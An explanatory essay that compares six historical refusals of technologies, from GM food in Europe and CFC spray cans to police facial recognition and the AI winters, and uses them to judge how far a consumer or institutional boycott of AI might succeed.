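Campaigns against earlier technologies sometimes led to laws, and a few made companies withdraw a product though no law required it. Six cases, from spray cans to AI, help explain why only some refusals lasted.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the AI research group AI Impacts, collects examples of people who could have profited from a technology but held back because it might harm others. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, names genetically modified crops and CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, as plausible examples. But the group has investigated only three cases in detail: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. Histories and official figures on the cases below suggest that buyers often had less noble reasons for refusing,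 or gave up very little by refusing.

### Genetically modified food in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) food comes from plants or animals whose genes scientists have altered directly. British shoppers bought it readily at first. In the summer of 1996, Zeneca's tomato paste, labelled "genetically altered", outsold all its competitors, according to Mohorčich's *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us about the Adoption* (2018). The paste was about 18% cheaper than ordinary paste, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*.

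Opposition to GM food then rose quickly between 1996 and 1999, from 33% to 53% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Europeans had recently come to distrust official assurances about food because of mad cow disease, which had nothing to do with GM crops.

The supermarket chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products from May 1998, and the other big British chains soon followed. The Ecologist's *Are our hands tied?* credits consumer pressure, but that pressure may have come from quite few people. Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers had demanded the change. When the lords asked how many, the answer was a rather small percentage, though even fewer had asked for GM food. Vallely's *Strange fruit?* notes that the GM tomato paste was selling quite well when shops took it off the shelves.

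European supermarkets had little to lose by dropping GM ingredients in response to complaints. Mohorčich explains that a few powerful chains dominated food shopping, competed fiercely on quality, and could already get non-GM ingredients from other suppliers. A modest number of complaints could therefore change what millions of people ate.

Governments were moving at the same time. Several countries had banned individual GM crops in 1997, before Iceland acted. An EU rule on labels took effect in September 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg, the five countries named in ASIL's *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, declared that they would hold up new approvals. The United States complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel found that the EU had kept up an unofficial moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, as USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and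 Marketing of Biotech Products* records. (Some accounts end it in 2002.)

The refusal of GM food largely didn't extend to animal feed. *Markets for non-genetically modified, identity-preserved soybean in the EU* (2015), a study by the European Commission's research service, estimated that 14 EU countries kept only about 8% of imported soybeans and 11% of imported soybean meal separate as non-GM. British supermarkets had promised pork and poultry from animals that ate no GM feed, but nearly all dropped the promise between 2010 and 2013. The Conversation's author, who supports GM food, noticed no reaction from customers. Organic Research Centre's *Consumers in the dark about GM in food chain* blames the supermarkets for keeping quiet about the change. Both could be right, since EU law doesn't require a label on meat from animals that ate GM feed.

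Farmers elsewhere kept planting GM crops during the moratorium, and the global area grew by 70%, from 39.9 million hectares in 1999 to 67.7 million in 2003. It reached a record 216 million hectares in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. Spain grows about 95% of the EU's GM crops on almost 70,000 hectares, according to Guerrero (2025) in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*. The EU therefore has roughly one in every 3,000 hectares of GM crops worldwide.

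Europe's refusal had some effect abroad. Mohorčich describes farmers outside the EU who avoided GM crops because European buyers might reject them. In the United States, pressure on food companies helped end sales of a GM potato and keep a GM wheat off the market. The GM crops that spread were used mostly for animal feed, processed ingredients and cotton, where shoppers rarely notice them. Research in Europe also declined, with field trials falling from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

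Campaigners got much of what they wanted, but this probably didn't make Europeans much safer. Most scientists consider approved GM foods as safe to eat as ordinary ones.

### Milk from cows treated with a growth hormone

American dairy farmers began injecting cows with rBST, a synthetic version of a natural growth hormone, in February 1994. It raised a cow's milk yield by roughly a tenth. Critics worried about human health and udder infections in the cows. Mohorčich credits American activists with delaying the hormone's introduction, but they didn't prevent it.

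Shoppers had trouble refusing milk from hormone-treated cows because they couldn't identify it. The Food and Drug Administration saw no meaningful difference between milk from treated and untreated cows, so it didn't require a label. Vermont required one until a federal appeals court blocked its law in 1996. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture found no sign that Americans drank less milk after the hormone went on sale.

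Dairies could still advertise milk from untreated cows, and more of them did over time. Then, within about a year, several large buyers switched to this milk. Starbucks and the grocer Kroger had switched by early 2008, and Walmart did the same for its own brand. Monsanto, which made the hormone, sold that business to Eli Lilly later in 2008 for $300 million.

The share of cows receiving the hormone fell from about 22% in 2002 to 17% in 2007 and 15% in 2014, according to Department of Agriculture surveys. Most of the fall came before Walmart's announcement, so the big retailers may have joined a trend that smaller dairies had started. Milk from treated cows could still go into cheese and other products whose makers had not promised to avoid it.

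Canada rejected the hormone in 1999 and the EU banned it from 2000, both largely to protect cows. The United States never banned it. Buyers there still achieved a lasting reduction in its use, but after two decades about one cow in seven was still getting the injections.

### Spray cans and the ozone layer

CFCs were once the usual gases for pushing deodorant and hairspray out of a can. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light.

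Many Americans stopped buying aerosol deodorant, even though using it put them in no more danger than anyone else. In a 2007 comparison of ozone and climate policy, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes that Americans cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. Estimates vary, partly because some cover all spray cans and others only those with CFCs, but histories agree that the market shrank well before the federal ban.

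People could switch to a roll-on deodorant or a pump spray at almost no cost. Manufacturers could use other propellants, some of them cheaper than CFCs. In June 1975, the wax and cleaning company S. C. Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon passed the first state ban. Federal agencies announced plans for a ban in October 1976 and prohibited most CFC spray cans from late 1978, with exceptions such as asthma inhalers.

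From 1975, companies could see a ban coming, so their decisions weren't due to customers alone. But of the six cases, this is the clearest example of ordinary buyers giving something up mainly to protect other people before the law required it.

Spray cans accounted for only about half of American CFC use. People went on buying fridges, air-conditioned cars and foam furniture, and few of them thought of these as CFC products. World production of the two main CFCs fell after 1974 but was back near its old peak by 1987, when governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs in every use. They later tightened the limits into a phase-out. The boycott had reduced emissions for several years, and it left American companies with less to lose from a treaty.

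### Police facial recognition

With facial recognition, sellers refused before most buyers did. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon barred American police from using its software for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police until there was a national law.

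None of the three companies gave up much. Microsoft said it wasn't selling to American police anyway, and Amazon had few known police customers. In 2023 IBM signed a contract to build the British government a biometric system that would include face matching.

Some public buyers refused as well. San Francisco banned its city agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, and Boston, Portland and other cities followed. Several of these limits soon weakened. Virginia almost completely stopped local police from using the technology in 2021 but allowed it again, with conditions, the next year, and New Orleans relaxed its ban in 2022. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

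Other police forces bought from little-known specialist companies. One of them, Clearview AI, told the BBC in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for American police, a figure nobody outside the company has confirmed. A federal audit in 2021 found that 20 of the 42 agencies it surveyed owned or used facial recognition.

The people police search for with facial recognition don't buy the software, so they can't limit its use by refusing to buy it. The same was true of the Dutch parents whose benefit claims an algorithm scored. But Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in 2020 after a false match, won a limit through a lawsuit. The city settled in 2024 by agreeing not to arrest anyone on the basis of facial recognition alone. The agreement restricts a dangerous use while letting police keep the software, and a court can enforce it.

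### Google Glass and its successors

Google began selling Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small screen, to selected testers in 2013 for $1,500. People nearby couldn't easily tell when it was recording. Some bars and cinemas banned it, and wearers became known as "glassholes". Google published advice on how to avoid the name, but stopped selling the consumer version in January 2015. It sold a version for factories and other workplaces until 2023.

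Social disapproval hurt Google Glass, but the device was also expensive, had a short battery life and didn't do much that a phone couldn't. Most people never considered buying one, so it is hard to say how many would have bought one if their friends had approved.

Camera glasses returned when companies fixed some of these problems. Snap tried first, in 2016, and wrote off about $40 million, mostly because many pairs went unsold. Meta and the owner of Ray-Ban then made glasses that look much like ordinary ones. The version they introduced in October 2023 started at $299, and they had sold two million pairs by early 2025. A small light shows when the camera is on, but a passer-by has to notice it and know what it means.

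The objections to Glass had led to no national law, so Meta was free to sell its own camera glasses. The new glasses also make a greater intrusion possible. In 2024 two Harvard students connected a pair to a face-searching website and identified strangers on the street. Because buyers refused Glass, people had several years with fewer face-worn cameras around them, but governments made little use of that time.

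### The AI winters

AI itself has lost its buyers at least twice. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review of AI for Britain's research council, and the government withdrew support from most of the country's AI laboratories. In 1974 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a $3-million-a-year programme at Carnegie Mellon University that hadn't produced the speech recognition the agency wanted.

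Funding for AI returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Many ran on Lisp machines, computers designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. A single machine could cost as much as a house. By 1987 ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun could run Lisp nearly as well for far less, and the Lisp machine market, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed. Symbolics, the leading manufacturer, went bankrupt in 1993. Customers had also found that expert systems were expensive to keep up to date and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. DARPA cut its AI spending again in the late 1980s.

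These buyers left because AI had disappointed them or because something cheaper met their needs, not because they wanted to make anyone safer. So AI Impacts lists the AI winters separately from technologies that people resisted out of concern for others.

Even so, the winters are evidence that AI companies can fail when buyers leave, and that a government can be the first buyer to leave. It's less clear how much the winters delayed today's AI. The computers of 1990 were far too slow to train anything like ChatGPT, however much money researchers had. Some of the most important work also continued on modest funding. Backpropagation, the method still used to train neural networks, became widely known in 1986, and its supporters kept developing it through the second winter. A frontier developer today could not continue on a university budget, so a similar loss of buyers would probably slow it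 much more.

### Features of the refusals that worked

The table compares the cases on five features that might explain the results.

| Case | Cheap substitutes? | Few gatekeepers? | Visible product? | State buyer? | Did a law follow? | What happened to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM food in Europe | Yes | Yes, supermarkets | On food labels, but not in meat | No | Yes, from 1997 | Rare in shops and fields, common in feed |
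| rBST in the United States | Yes | Yes, dairies and grocers | Only where dairies chose to label | No | No national ban | Fell from 22% of cows to 15% in 12 years |
| CFC spray cans | Yes | Partly, some large brands | Yes | No | Yes, in 1978 | Fell sharply, then almost ended |
| Police facial recognition | Not for quick searches of large databases | No | No | Yes | In some cities and states | Continued through other vendors |
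| Google Glass | Yes, a phone | Yes, a single maker | Yes | No | No national law | Ended for consumers, then returned in other brands |
| AI winters | Yes, for Lisp machines | Yes, research funders | To its buyers | Yes, the main funder | No | Collapsed, then recovered |

Easy substitutes seem to matter most. In all five cases where use fell substantially, most buyers could easily do without the product. The police, who could not easily replace facial recognition, mostly kept it.

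Gatekeepers can speed up a refusal, as supermarkets did with GM food and restaurant chains did with eggs from caged hens, but only if they support the refusal or at least don't object to it. Buyers also need to be able to see the technology when they choose a product. Europeans who avoided GM tomatoes still ate chickens raised on GM soya, and Americans who gave up hairspray containing CFCs still drove cars with air conditioners that used them.

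Without a law, buyers' refusals lasted only as long as their reasons for refusing. Camera glasses came back once they looked better, and AI came back once it worked. The exception is rBST, whose use kept falling. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* similarly finds that, in its own cases, social norms were especially strong when combined with enforced rules.

AI Impacts also concludes that limiting the use of a technology can slow its development. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants from about 1970. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. The fall in European field trials of GM crops fits this account, but facial recognition doesn't, because it kept improving with other customers. To slow development, a refusal probably has to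 cover most of the places where engineers could learn.

### Why six cases are weak evidence

Nobody can calculate how often refusals succeed from a list like this. All six cases are here because they are well known, and a product's disappearance is more memorable than a campaign that changed nothing. In 1930 an American musicians' union spent about half a million dollars on advertisements asking people to reject recorded music in cinemas. Audiences preferred films with sound, and hardly anyone remembers the campaign. There must be many others like it. AI Impacts' method makes this bias worse, because its researchers find cases by brainstorming, asking people and reading, and look specifically for technologies that people resisted.

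Law and demand also changed together. European governments restricted GM crops while supermarkets were withdrawing them, and governments and supermarkets could each cite the other's actions as evidence of what the public wanted. S. C. Johnson gave up CFCs when a state ban was already coming. Some of these refusals might have faded, as the one against Google Glass did, if the laws had come five years later, and some of the laws might never have passed if nobody had stopped buying.

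It is also unclear how tempting the technologies were. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its own cases demonstrate much restraint. More nuclear power, for example, would have made the air cleaner for everybody, but no single company could have charged for that. A supermarket that stopped selling a cheap tomato paste gave up little money compared with what investors expect frontier AI to make.

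With only six cases, it is easy to find features that seem to explain the outcomes after the fact. The comparison is more useful for seeing what a boycott of AI lacks than for predicting whether one would succeed.

### How AI compares

This table rates three kinds of AI on the same features. "Good" means the feature makes refusal easier, so having no state buyer counts as good. The ratings are judgements and would change if the technology or the law changed.

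| Feature | Consumer chatbots | Workplace tools | Military systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap substitutes | Mixed: easy to switch brands, harder to give up all of them | Poor in programming, mixed elsewhere | Poor: armies fear falling behind |
| Few gatekeepers | Mixed: app stores matter, but anyone can use a website | Good in principle: employers and software companies decide | Mixed: few suppliers, but rivals replace those that refuse |
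| Visible product | Mixed: clear to the user, not to others | Poor: often hidden inside other software | Poor: often secret |
| No state buyer | Good: individuals and advertisers pay | Mixed: governments buy, but businesses buy far more | Poor: the state is the customer |
| Law likely to follow | Mixed: regulators have acted, usually on narrower problems | Mixed: unions and public buyers have won limits | Poor: the state would have to restrict itself |

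Of the technologies that buyers refused, GM food looks most like chatbots, and the campaign against it has encouraged people who want to pause AI. Its protests were often small, yet they succeeded against rich companies. Monsanto alone spent $5 million on one European advertising campaign in 1998. But activists won by persuading supermarkets, and OpenAI reaches most of its users without a retailer. Apple and Google could remove chatbots from their app stores, though Google sells a chatbot itself and Apple has built AI into its phones. GM tomatoes also offered shoppers little beyond a lower price, whereas many students and workers would miss ChatGPT.

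Workplace AI has better gatekeepers. A software company that switched off an AI feature by default could reduce its use by millions of people, much as Walmart's dairy buyers could affect thousands of farms. So far, these companies have mostly switched AI features on by default. A label could help customers who prefer human work, but as with milk, it would depend on sellers' honesty because people often can't tell from the product how it was made. Refusal seems most promising where a person can do the job almost as cheaply as AI and clients care who does it, as some do with illustration or counselling.

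Military AI resembles police facial recognition in nearly every respect. When Anthropic insisted on limits in 2026, OpenAI took its place within hours, just as specialist vendors supplied the police after Amazon stopped. The AI winters show that a military funder can lose interest in AI that doesn't work, but that offers little hope to people who worry that military AI might work very well.

AI also differs from most of these technologies in how its danger may grow. AI Impacts points out that someone worried about nuclear waste will probably consider two power stations about twice as bad as one. The harm from CFCs, and from companion chatbots that hurt some of their users, also grows roughly in proportion to use, so halving their use would roughly halve the harm. But if one sufficiently powerful AI system could cause a global catastrophe, a refusal as widespread as Europe's rejection of GM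 crops would not be enough, because a single developer elsewhere could still build one.
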